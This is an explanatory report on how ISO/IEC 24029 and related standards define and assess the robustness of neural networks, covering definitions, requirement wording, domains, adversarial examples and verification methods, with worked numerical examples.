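# Robustness of Neural Networks in Technical Standards: Terms, Concepts and Methods of Assessment

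## Technical standards and the ISO/IEC 24029 series

Technical standards for artificial intelligence define robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance when circumstances change. A face-recognition camera that works at noon but fails at dusk is not robust. The main international documents on assessing robustness in neural networks are the three parts of ISO/IEC 24029, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of existing methods, Part 2 (2023) covers mathematical proof, and the draft of Part 3 (2025) covers statistical measurement.

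A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out terms, requirements or methods so that different parties can work to the same description. When a hospital buys a scanner that contains a neural network, the hospital, the manufacturer and the inspector all need "robust" to mean the same thing. They can cite a numbered standard in the contract instead of writing the definition themselves.

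### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers, the input, and calculates another number or list of numbers, the output. The calculation runs through many small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum, for instance "replace anything below zero with zero":

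$$\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The results of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The weights $w$ and constants $b$ determine how the network behaves, so two networks with the same design but different weights are different functions.

Part 2 uses the example of a network that classifies pictures. The input is the intensity of every pixel, the network computes a probability for each class on a fixed list (car, airplane and so on), and the output is the label with the highest probability. In regression, the output is a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand in megawatts. This difference matters for robustness because a label either stays the same or changes, while somebody has to decide whether a forecast that moves from 412 to 413 megawatts has changed enough to count.

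Developers usually collect training data, made up of inputs paired with correct answers, and a program gradually adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the network's answers and the correct ones. The developers then test the network on examples not used in training, called test data. The share of correct answers on the test data is a common measure of performance. If test examples slip into the training data, a network can score well through something close to memorization, so ISO/IEC recommends in the Part 3 draft that the content of the two sets be independent as far as is practical.

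Even a clean test set is a very small sample of the possible inputs. According to Part 2, an ordinary colour image with $n$ pixels can take at most $256^{3n}$ different values. For a 32 by 32 pixel thumbnail, that number has about 7,400 digits. Most of those images are meaningless static, but the meaningful ones still outnumber any test set, and a good score doesn't show how the network handles the ones it wasn't tested on.

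### Natural perturbations and adversarial examples

A perturbation is a specified change to an input or its conditions. Many perturbations are natural. If a parked car is photographed at noon and again at dusk in the rain, nearly every pixel changes even though the car is the same. Part 2 gives a medical example. Two scans of the same patient are never identical, because the patient turns slightly, the light in the room changes or the image processing adds noise.

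An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong output. For example, a spammer may misspell a few words so that a filter lets the message through but a person can still read it. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice.

Such a faint change can have a large effect, while random noise of the same size has almost none, because the attacker's changes to the pixels all push the score in the same direction. Suppose that, for small changes, the network's score for "car" behaves like a weighted sum of the thumbnail's 3,072 pixel values (three colours for each pixel), and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise moves each value up or down by 2, on a scale from 0 to 255, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 1. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move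 each value by 2 in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 2 \approx 61$.

Over very small input changes, many real networks behave enough like a weighted sum for this method to work. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, which ISO/IEC lists in the Part 3 draft as a way to produce adversarial inputs, chooses the direction of its changes on this principle. A network can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail against an attacker, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the kind of change.

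### Who writes the standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are federations of national standards bodies. They share a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles artificial intelligence. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and its secretariat is ANSI, the American national body. Its members are countries, which send experts and vote. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts attended SC 42's plenary meeting in Singapore in April 2026, according to VietnamPlus in *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing*.

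Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, run jointly by the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. It adopts international texts where suitable and writes its own, chiefly to support European Union law such as the AI Act. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, reports 44 published standards and 48 in preparation at SC 42 in July 2026, compared with 18 and 35 at JTC 21.

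The two committees overlap on robustness. SC 42 prepared Part 2 in collaboration with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement, a cooperation treaty between ISO and CEN. In December 2023, CEN and CENELEC adopted the 2021 text of Part 1 as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The international and European editions of Part 1 therefore contain the same overview under slightly different reference numbers.

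### Reports, standards and drafts

The letters in a reference number show the type of document. "TR" stands for technical report, which provides information and contains no requirements. Part 1 is a technical report, so a supplier's claim that a product conforms to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is meaningless. "TS" stands for technical specification, which can contain requirements but is based on a lower level of agreement than a full standard. A number with neither, like that of Part 2, belongs to an International Standard.

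ISO (2026) describes the route to that status in its monthly bulletin. A committee draft first circulates among the specialists. Once they reach consensus, the text becomes a draft International Standard (DIS) and goes to all member bodies. At least 75% of those voting must approve it. The final draft (FDIS) then goes to a second vote with the same threshold.

The cover of the 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2 warns that the text is subject to change and may not be called an International Standard until it is published. It also states that voters may have to judge a draft by its potential to be referred to in national regulations. A draft's wording therefore deserves a close reading while it can still change, but a buyer should not put it into a contract as though it were settled.

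### Shall, should, may and can

ISO and IEC draft their documents under common editorial rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2. These rules give four ordinary verbs fixed meanings.

| Verb | Force | An instance in Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | Clearly defined attributes determine the domain, the set of inputs for the network |
| should | Recommendation | Training data represent the data that the network will meet in use |
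| may | Permission | Developers use a stability criterion when they compare models |
| can | Possibility or fact | Robustness properties are local or global |

In the second row, the word "should" makes representative training data a recommendation in Part 2, although most engineers would call it basic good practice. A developer whose training pictures include no night scenes does not break a requirement by that omission alone. An assessor can criticise the choice but cannot record a failure to conform.

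ISO/IEC uses "may" for comparing two networks by their stability, so the comparison is optional. For it to be accurate, however, the networks "shall" perform the same task, and the criterion "shall" cover the same domain and prove the same objective. The Part 3 draft similarly combines requirements and recommendations over a system's life. An organisation "shall" define pass/fail thresholds, and "should" carry out a final robustness assessment when it retires the network.

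"Shall" is also weaker in a standard than a lawyer would expect, because standards are voluntary. The word binds a company only if the company claims conformity, or if a contract or government requires it to follow the standard.

### What a definitions clause does

Clause 3 of an ISO/IEC document, "Terms and definitions", gives definitions that readers can substitute for the defined terms wherever they appear. Part 2 defines eighteen terms, including "attribute", which is a property or characteristic of an object that people or machines can distinguish quantitatively or qualitatively. This definition makes the requirement for clearly defined attributes more demanding, because "difficult images" is an attribute only if a person or program can tell which images are difficult.

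Many definitions come from elsewhere. ISO/IEC took the definition of "attribute" from a 2017 standard on measurement and changed one word, "entity", to "object". Part 2 also adopts all the terms in two general AI standards, ISO/IEC 22989:2022 and ISO/IEC 23053:2022. Because these references are dated, they cover only the 2022 editions. As of June 2026, ISO lists draft amendments on generative AI to both standards. Once these are published, their new terms will not apply in Part 2 unless SC 42 revises it.

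Part 2 defines "model checking" as a "formal expression of a theory", which reads like a definition of "model". Elsewhere the document uses the term for a technique that finds out whether a system meets a requirement, so the official definition makes no sense there. Specialists will not be misled because they already know the term, but a newcomer or a court that relies on the definition might be.

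Clause 3 of the Part 3 draft imports the terms of the same two general standards and adds one term, "stability", which Part 2 already defines in different words. The draft cites Part 2 among the documents it depends on, but clause 3 does not import Part 2's terms. If the published text keeps this arrangement, two parts of the series will define the same word differently.

### The three parts and where they stand

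Part 1 appeared in March 2021 and runs to 31 pages. It classifies assessment methods as statistical, formal or empirical; the empirical methods include field trials and benchmarking. An annex covers ways to perturb data.

Part 2, published in August 2023, covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques that can prove a property for every input in a set. It describes a process of modelling the system precisely, stating the requirement mathematically, and then applying a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. One example question is whether changing the value of an arbitrary pixel changes the label on a given picture. The answer for a given network and picture is either yes or no, but finding it may take more computation than is feasible.

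Part 3 covers statistical methods, which estimate robustness from a sample of inputs. Their results are less certain than a proof but cover a much wider range of conditions. DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* gives 22 August 2023 as the start of the work, three weeks after Part 2 came out, and places it in SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. The draft is dated 8 December 2025. Greece's standards body opened ISO/IEC's draft (2026) to public comment from 2 February to 27 March 2026, and the Serbian catalogue entry for the draft gives 28 April as the end of the enquiry.

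In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed Part 3 as under development, with the vote closed. The next steps are registration as a final draft, a second vote and publication. The Luxembourg data sheet of July 2026 lists the "24029 series" among published standards, but it names no parts and could be referring only to Parts 1 and 2. Part 2 gives a rough idea of the timing. Voting on its draft ended on 4 October 2022, its final draft was registered by January 2023, and it was published in August 2023, ten months after the vote. At the same pace, Part 3 would be published in early 2027, but the timing could differ and the wording could still change.

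All of these texts are for sale. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for Part 1 and 67 for the 16-page draft of Part 3. Sellers show only the opening pages of the published parts for free. Restricting access in this way is now disputed where European law relies on standards. In the following sections, the wording of Part 2 comes from the free sample of the 2023 edition, and the wording of Part 3 comes from the draft of 8 December 2025. The account of Part 1 is based on its official summary and table of contents.

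## What the standards mean by robustness

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", and the Part 3 draft repeats this definition. Other standards use slightly different wording, which affects which systems count as robust.

### Five definitions side by side

The phrase "any circumstances" also appeared in the 2021 draft of ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary whose terms Parts 2 and 3 use. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, trace the phrase through several standards and call the definition widely accepted.

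ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, an organised list of characteristics for judging a product. According to Wang and colleagues, its 2022 draft used the words "level of performance" in defining robustness. The wording has since changed. arc42, an online catalogue of software qualities, quotes the standard's definition of a robust system as one that maintains its "level of functional correctness" under any circumstances. Citations of this definition therefore need to give the edition.

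The American standards institute NIST uses a weaker phrase in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance under "a variety of circumstances". NIST took the phrase from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (TS 5723, 2022), which gives more than one definition for some characteristics because different fields use the words differently.

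Software engineers had a definition of robustness long before any of these. *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in the online systems engineering guide SEBoK, quotes the 2010 wording from the ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 vocabulary. A robust system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

| Document | What the system keeps up | In which circumstances |
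|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | Its level of performance | Any |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2021 draft | Its level of performance | Any |
| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | Its level of functional correctness | Any |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, as used by NIST | Its level of performance | A variety |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, 2010 wording | Correct functioning | Invalid inputs or stressful conditions |

None of the five states how much worse a system may get before it stops being robust.

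### "Under any circumstances"

Taken literally, this phrase means that no system is robust. Suppose a network labels 95% of photographs correctly. Circumstances could change so that it receives only photographs of the kind it mislabels, and its accuracy would fall to zero. The same could happen to any classifier that makes mistakes. ISO/IEC also notes in Part 1 that the definition covers hardware failure, so a cut camera cable counts as a circumstance.

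In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) conclude that some conditions of use will always lower a model's performance, and that it generally makes little sense to demand robustness to everything. They base this on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show roughly that no learning method does well on every possible problem.

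ISO/IEC can hardly intend the literal reading either. Part 1 gives robustness to inputs unlike the training data as an example of a badly defined goal, because a network could meet it fully or not at all depending on which inputs someone picks. "Any circumstances" is even vaguer, so the definition would also be a badly defined goal if a developer used it as one. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) uses "varying conditions" instead. The Part 3 draft requires an organisation to document the domain of use and the criteria for the unusual circumstances it considers. The workable reading is therefore "any of the circumstances that the parties have listed", and drawing up that list is a separate task.

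The phrase "a variety of circumstances" has the opposite problem, because almost any system satisfies it. For example, a camera that works at both noon and one o'clock works in a variety of circumstances.

The older software definition comes closest to specifying the circumstances, but "invalid inputs" suits ordinary programs better than neural networks. A payment program can reject 31 February as an invalid date, but a network that classifies skin lesions receives a grid of pixel values, and a photograph of a sofa is a valid grid. Unless the designers have added a way to reject such images, the network will compute a probability for each type of lesion, and it's hard to say what functioning correctly would mean in that case.

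### "Its level of performance"

The published version of ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines performance as a "measurable result". Read literally, this includes a network's electricity consumption. Software engineers usually use the term to mean speed, as arc42 notes, while AI developers use it to mean how well the system does its task.

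"Functional correctness" removes this ambiguity. If an overheating processor slows a network from 20 milliseconds to 2 seconds per picture but every label stays the same, the network has kept its functional correctness, even though it is now too slow to spot pedestrians from a moving car. A buyer who adopts the definition in 25059 gets a clearer requirement but has to specify speed separately.

Correctness has several measures, and a system can score well on one and poorly on another. Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robustness in the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a shoplifter detector whose operators may accept false alarms as long as it catches most thieves.

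Suppose 100 thefts take place in front of such a detector in daylight. It flags 90 of them and also 60 honest customers, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 60%. In dim light, it flags 60 of another 100 thefts and only 10 honest customers, so its recall falls to 60% but its precision rises to 86%. A shop would consider the detector robust to dim light if it cared about not accusing honest customers, but not if it cared about catching thieves.

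### "Maintain"

If "maintain" means giving the same answer, a program that answers "no tumour" for every scan is as robust as a system can be. If 1% of patients have tumours, the program is also correct 99% of the time, and neither blur nor a deliberate attack on the image can lower that figure, even though the program never finds a tumour.

Even this program isn't robust under all circumstances, because its accuracy falls to 90% if it is used in a clinic where 10% of patients have tumours.

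Freiesleben and Grote explain that robustness is meaningful only when a change could affect the result but has little or no effect. In the example, no change to the scan can affect the constant answer, so its robustness is trivial.

Stability can also be a bad sign in real systems. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision, so it can explain the decision only if it depends on the network. Freiesleben and Grote cite research in which these maps were robust to the specifics of the model.

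The word "maintain" is harder to apply when comparing two useful models. For example, model A's accuracy might fall from 95% to 85% in fog, while model B's falls from 70% to 66%.

| Reading of "maintain" | Model A | Model B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 4 | B |
| Share of the original score kept | 89% | 94% | B |
| Errors per 100 inputs, before and after | 5, then 15 | 30, then 34 | B |
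| Correct answers per 100 in fog | 85 | 66 | A |
| Stays above a floor of 80% | Yes | No | A |

B is more robust under any reading that compares a model with its own starting performance. The phrase "its level of performance" suggests that comparison, and the ISO/IEC Part 3 draft uses it for tests based on performance drops, where a smaller drop means a more robust system. With a maximum allowed drop of five points, B would pass and A would fail, even though A makes half as many mistakes in fog as B makes in clear weather. A is more robust under the older phrase "function correctly", which doesn't refer to an earlier level of performance.

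Freiesleben and Grote partly avoid this result by holding that analysing robustness is meaningful only once a model performs well enough in ordinary conditions. This rules out the constant program and may rule out B, but they give no figure for "well enough". A requirement therefore needs to set a minimum performance in ordinary conditions as well as a limit on how far performance may drop.

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises evaluations that rely on accuracy and similar scores for lacking a theoretical justification, and proposes a metric derived from a theory of model validation called Posterior Agreement. The ISO/IEC definitions tie robustness to performance, so they leave little room for replacing these scores with such a metric.

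### "Ability of an AI system"

A system can have an ability it never uses. A camera system in Seville, for example, may be robust to snow even if it has never snowed there. Freiesleben and Grote make the same point about tests: a system is robust if its performance would hold under changed conditions.

ISO/IEC 25059 replaces "ability" with "degree". Wang and colleagues interpret "degree" as requiring a measurable level of robustness, whereas "ability" suggests that robustness is either present or absent.

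The word "system" also matters, because a system can be robust even when its neural network is not. The ISO/IEC Part 3 draft allows for robustness through organisational measures, such as detecting an unusual condition and handing control to an operator. A delivery robot whose network misreads the road in fog could count as robust if it detects the fog and calls a human driver. A supplier whose robustness claim relies on an operator should say so, because the buyer will have to employ one.

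### Robustness as a relation

Freiesleben and Grote start from everyday speech, in which people call a coffee machine robust without saying more. Nobody can test a claim like that. They argue that a complete claim involves four things, which a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays can illustrate:

- The target is what should stay stable, for instance the share of correct diagnoses.
- The modifier is what changes, for instance the X-ray machine.
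- The domain is the set of changes that count, for instance a switch to any of the five machines a hospital owns.
- The tolerance is how far the target may move, for instance five percentage points.

Freiesleben and Grote use "domain" to mean a range of changes, whereas ISO/IEC uses it to mean the set of inputs that a network is meant to handle. This report therefore uses "range" for Freiesleben and Grote's term from here on.

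They also write the definition as a formula. With $T$ for the target, $M$ for the modifier, $D_M$ for the range and $\alpha_T$ for the tolerance, the target is robust if and only if

$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T$$

The function $d_T$ measures the distance between the original target and the target after the change. The notation $do(M)=m$ comes from research on causality and means that someone sets the modifier to the value $m$ rather than waiting for it to take that value. Suppose the hospital uses its oldest machine only for emergency patients. A low score on that machine could come from the machine or from the patients. To find out which, a tester would have to X-ray similar patients on that machine and a newer one.

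The words "for all" make this a worst-case standard. If the score drops by 1 point on four of the machines and by 12 on the fifth, the average drop is 3.2 points, which is within a tolerance of 5. But the network isn't robust over that range, because the drop on the fifth machine exceeds the limit. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with methods that weight each scenario by its likelihood, under which the average can be good despite a rare disaster. The requirement "the drop stays below 5 points" doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the average drop or the worst one.

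Robustness can be a matter of degree or a yes-or-no question, and the same numbers illustrate both. The smallest tolerance this network would meet is 12 points, which measures its degree of robustness. Whether the network is robust depends on how 12 compares with the hospital's limit.

The formula oddly penalizes improvements as well as drops, because it measures the distance between two scores. Suppose a detector of drowsy drivers is 80% correct by day and 90% correct at night under an infrared lamp. Its score changes by 10 points, so with a tolerance of 5 points it does not count as robust to nightfall. It would pass the test in the Part 3 draft, which counts only drops. A purchaser will normally prefer that test.

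Freiesleben and Grote's theory is broader than the standards because its target can be a single prediction or the explanation that accompanies it. For example, a bank could test whether a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes, without knowing the correct decision.

Tamponi and colleagues build on this theory and reduce it to two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They start from the common intuition that small changes in a robust model's input cause small changes in its output, then ask which changes, which output and how small. The answers depend on where people use the system, so a network that is robust in one setting may not be in another.

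Their two questions are easier to remember than four terms, but a short answer can look more complete than it is. For example, "robust to fog" answers "to what" but leaves out how thick the fog may be.

### A sentence with four blanks

The theory and the two questions lead to a model sentence for a complete claim:

> The system's [measure and starting value] falls by no more than [tolerance] when [condition] varies over [range].

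A supplier of medical scanners might fill it in like this: "The system correctly labels 95% of scans at normal image brightness, and this share falls by no more than 3 percentage points when brightness varies between 70% and 130% of normal."

Each blank prevents a different way of evading the requirement. Without the starting value, a model as weak as B can pass because its performance drops only slightly. Without the tolerance, a drop of any size is acceptable. Without the condition, the claim again covers "any circumstances". Without the range, a supplier can test brightness at only 99% and 101% of normal and report success.

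Without a comparison to the starting value, the sentence can't express a requirement such as "at least 80% correct" on its own. That statement is false for model B both before and after the fog, so the formula would count B as robust because nothing has changed. Writing the starting value into the first blank solves the problem. For example, a starting value of 95% minus 3 points gives a minimum of 92%.

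ISO/IEC already asks for most of these details in the Part 3 draft, although the definition doesn't mention them. An organisation must set thresholds and document its domain of use, the unusual circumstances it considers and, where the method requires it, the behaviour it expects.

### Accuracy and generalisation

Accuracy is the share of correct answers under one set of conditions. Robustness describes how that share, or another measure, changes when the conditions change. Freiesleben and Grote describe a network that diagnosed the eye disease diabetic retinopathy as well as certified ophthalmologists did. In a field study in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the images because of poor lighting, so it was accurate but not robust to the lighting in the clinics. A model can also be robust but inaccurate, as Model B is.

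In the usual technical sense, a model generalises if it makes few errors on new examples drawn from the same source as its training data. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) repeats a well-known example of a model that has learned to predict "cow" from grass. If the training and new photographs were all taken in pastures, the model generalises well. But it fails when the cow is on a beach, so it isn't robust to a change of background.

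Freiesleben and Grote consider generalisation in this sense necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They also discuss a wider notion, "out-of-distribution generalisation", which means doing well on data from a different source. They prefer "robustness", partly because the wider notion doesn't specify which new data count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. This is a weak reason, since anyone could specify the same four things for "generalisation". Their better reason is the range of targets that robustness can have, since it would be odd to say that an explanation generalises when it merely stays the same.

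Robustness also covers cases in which the correct answer for the same input changes. A model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms might have learned in 2020 that a dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of the disease. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated and these symptoms were less common among patients. A model that still made the same predictions from the same symptoms would have become less accurate.

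### Reliability and resilience

The standards contradict each other on how robustness relates to reliability. In ISO/IEC 25059, robustness is one part of reliability. The same is true in TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems, which lists robustness next to maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Wang and colleagues point out that robustness instead includes reliability in ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 report on trustworthy AI, and in the 2021 draft of 22989.

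An engineer judges reliability against specified functions, conditions and operating times. Suppose a camera that inspects bottles in a factory works for three years without a fault under the lamps named in its specification, then starts to reject good bottles when the factory installs brighter lamps. The camera was reliable but not robust to a change of lighting. If the specification had covered both kinds of lamp, the same failure would have counted against its reliability. The hierarchy in 25059 therefore makes sense when the specified conditions include unusual ones, and the parties to a contract can avoid the dispute by listing those conditions in it.

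Philosophers use "reliability" in yet another way. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, observes that people usually interpret confidence in a model's outputs as a matter of reliability, and argues that robustness matters too. Grote, Genin and Sullivan open their survey, *Reliability in Machine Learning*, with models that are accurate in training but fail in use. An engineer working from ISO/IEC 24029 would call this a failure of robustness.

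ISO/IEC 9837, *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (June 2026), is a new standard on resilience. Its draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes resilience as the ability to provide a required capability in the face of adversity. A system can do this by withstanding the adversity or by recovering from it, and recovery is what distinguishes resilience from robustness. If a flood of garbled text brings down a translation service for ten minutes before it returns to normal, the service is resilient as long as its users can tolerate the outage, but it isn't robust to garbled text, because its performance collapsed.

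The boundary between robustness and resilience isn't firm. Wang and colleagues cite research that treats the two as the same thing in machine learning, while ISO/IEC 22989 has separate headings for robustness, reliability and resilience. The practical difference for someone writing a requirement is that a resilience requirement must specify how quickly the system has to recover, and the four-blank sentence has no place for that.

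### Whether a definition with blanks settles anything

One objection is that a definition with four blanks allows trivial claims. For example, the maker of a poor scanner could claim that its accuracy, 70% at the normal setting, falls by no more than 40 points when brightness varies between 99% and 101% of normal. This claim fills in every blank and is probably true. Freiesleben and Grote concede that the user chooses the range and that the choice depends on the context, so the same network can be robust under one user's definition and not under another's. Tamponi and colleagues similarly argue that the standards' generic guidance leaves developers with too much to interpret and invites arbitrary choices.

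With the blanks, however, the parties know what they have to specify, and worthless claims are easy to recognize. Anyone who reads "40 points" and "99% to 101%" can see that the scanner's maker has promised almost nothing, whereas the phrase "robust under any circumstances" would have left both numbers out.

Filling in the blanks also helps a buyer compare offers. One supplier might promise that accuracy will drop by at most 3 points for brightness between 70% and 130%, and another by at most 2 points between 90% and 110%. Neither offer is plainly better, but the buyer now knows to ask the second supplier for results at 70%. The buyer can also disprove either promise by finding one brightness setting within its range at which accuracy falls by 6 points.

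The objection still applies to whether the numbers are good enough. In Part 1, ISO/IEC calls the evaluation of robustness case-specific because organisations have different goals. The Part 3 draft requires them to justify their thresholds with regard to the use case, existing knowledge and good practice, but it gives no figure that a threshold for performance drops must meet. An assessor can challenge a tolerance of 40 points as bad practice only if the field has a practice to compare it with. Eye clinics may be able to agree on how many missed cases a screening programme can accept, but a committee that writes for every industry has no basis for choosing that number.

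## Domain and perturbation

The condition and range in a robustness claim depend on what the network is for. A network that processes road-camera images in Oslo routinely has to handle heavy snow, but one that reads mammograms never does. In Part 2, ISO/IEC therefore calls robustness inseparable from the network's domain, which is the set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment.

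### Describing a domain by its attributes

Part 2 illustrates the definition with the requirements for a face-capture system. Faces measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically needs more than 70% of the face in view. The system detects half-profiles less accurately. It works best with the camera at face height and gets worse when the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on.

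This specification is usable because a person can measure a picture and tell whether it meets the first two requirements. A face 35 pixels wide, for example, lies outside the domain. The numbers also define the edge of the domain, which a description like "clear pictures of faces" would not. ISO/IEC notes that attributes let a developer generate new inputs from existing ones, so a tester can test near that edge by shrinking a 60-pixel face to 40 pixels or covering 29% of it.

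However, the example gives no figure for the lower accuracy on half-profiles, and its angles mark where performance starts to fall, which may not be where the domain ends. It also leaves out lighting, so a face in near darkness can meet every requirement on the list, and the network could fail inside its own domain. According to Part 2, establishing a domain involves specifying all the attributes essential for the network to do its job, and for a face camera these surely include brightness. Developers of self-driving cars write a similar description, the operational design domain, for the whole vehicle.

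### Bounded domains

ISO/IEC calls a domain bounded if it contains a finite number of objects. For example, the set of all 8-bit colour images with $n$ pixels is bounded because it contains $256^{3n}$ images. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value has 256 possible levels. English sentences form an unbounded domain, because there is no limit to how many someone could write.

Mathematicians use "bounded" differently, for a set that stays within limits. Brightness levels between 70% and 130% of normal are bounded in that sense, but the range contains infinitely many values, so it is unbounded in Part 2's sense until a computer rounds them to a finite number. The limits matter more than the number of values to someone writing a requirement. ISO/IEC addresses limits separately, by recommending that the attributes in a robustness specification be bounded.

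### Local and global robustness

Local robustness concerns changes to one given input. In Part 2's example, a network correctly labels a picture "car". The network is locally robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees if it gives the same label to every version of that picture rotated within that range. A proof of this covers every angle in the range, but only for that picture.

Global robustness covers every input in the domain, but defining it as local robustness at every input would make it unachievable for any useful classifier, as *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Suppose someone turns a picture of a car into a picture of a truck in a thousand tiny steps. At some step the label changes. The pictures just before and after that step are almost identical but get different labels, so neither is locally robust.

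Researchers have found ways around this problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, limit how much the network's confidence in each label may differ between any two neighbouring inputs. For example, its confidence in "car" may fall from 51% to 49%, which changes the label, but not from 90% to 10%. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* instead adds a "no answer" output that the network can give near the border between two labels. Wang and colleagues compare several such definitions and find no agreement among them, so a contract that asks for global robustness needs to include the definition.

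### Air traffic and pixels

A global property is easier to state when each input means something by itself. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype networks for it take five inputs, namely the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz's group tested the property that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A low score means good advice in this system. *SpecRepair* (2021) lists the conditions as

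$$\text{distance} \ge 55{,}947.691, \qquad \text{own speed} \ge 1{,}145, \qquad \text{other aircraft's speed} \le 60$$

An aviation engineer can read and dispute these limits. The group proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

A property that is easy to state can still be the wrong requirement. The group also tested whether "clear of conflict" could get the worst score under similar conditions, and found that it could in 35 networks. The paper explains that this behaviour is acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away.

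The same approach fails for pictures. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines global robustness over a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each input. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour thumbnail, the bounds are 0 and 255 for each of the 3,072 values, so the box contains every possible thumbnail, and nearly all of them are random noise. Narrower bounds wouldn't help, because the top left pixel of a real photograph can have any colour. Whether a picture shows a car depends on the pattern across many pixels, which a separate range for each value can't describe.

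One response is to keep meaningless noise in the domain, as the property in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) does. This makes the test stricter than necessary, so a network may fail it only on images that no camera would record.

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) replaced the box with a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures, here of handwritten digits. They call a classifier globally robust if, for a stated share of random starting points, it correctly labels every picture generated from the point and its close neighbours. Even an approximate check of this requires tens of thousands of local checks, so they searched instead for violations, pairs of nearby starting points whose pictures the classifier labels differently. Both of their search methods found such pairs in less than a minute. In a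 separate experiment on plain accuracy, one small classifier scored 99.79% on the ordinary test set and 92.82% on digits from a generator whose training data included rotated, sheared and shifted examples.

These results depend on how realistic the generated digits are. Five people looked at 100 of them and correctly identified 96. Two generators with separate training data also gave similar scores, which suggests that the choice of generator mattered little for digits. Street scenes vary far more, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same would hold for them.

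### In-domain and OOD robustness

In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC distinguishes in-domain robustness from out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions that can occur within the intended domain. OOD robustness concerns conditions that typically occur outside that domain, or data distributed differently from the data inside it. The draft's examples use a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany.

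| Condition | Heading in the draft | Recordings that a test could use |
|---|---|---|
| Distant speech, a poor microphone or a corrupted file | In-domain | Clean recordings, and copies with the noise added |
| Borrowed words, such as English technical terms that have become German | In-domain | Sentences with and without such words |
| Austrian German | OOD | A second set of recordings, from Austria |
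| 80% male and 20% female speakers instead of equal shares | OOD | The existing recordings in new proportions |

The domain boundary affects how a failure is interpreted. The recogniser fails at the job it was built for if it can't handle "Computer" in a German sentence, but a failure on "Jänner", the Austrian word for January, falls outside that job. ISO/IEC explains that users can learn from a test on Austrian German what to expect if they use the system in Austria, but that the test does not mean the system is designed for Austrians.

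This gives suppliers a reason to define the domain narrowly. A supplier who leaves background noise out of the domain can describe every failure in a noisy call centre as an OOD result. A buyer can spot the omission only by comparing the supplier's documentation with the conditions in which the system will operate.

### The changed mix of speakers

The fourth row of the table is unusual because every recording in the new mix is of a kind that the system already handles. Part 2 defines a domain as a set, so a domain that contains men's and women's speech is the same whether women make 50% of the calls or 20%. The Part 3 draft counts the change as a robustness concern because it treats a domain as a set of inputs together with how often each kind occurs.

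Suppose the recogniser gets 85% of men's words right and 95% of women's. With equal shares, it scores 90%. With 80% men, it scores

$$0.8 \times 85\% + 0.2 \times 95\% = 87\%$$

The score falls by 3 points, although the network handles each recording exactly as before. If the two accuracies were swapped, the score would rise to 93%. A test that checks only for drops would then detect no problem, even though one caller in five would still get the worse service.

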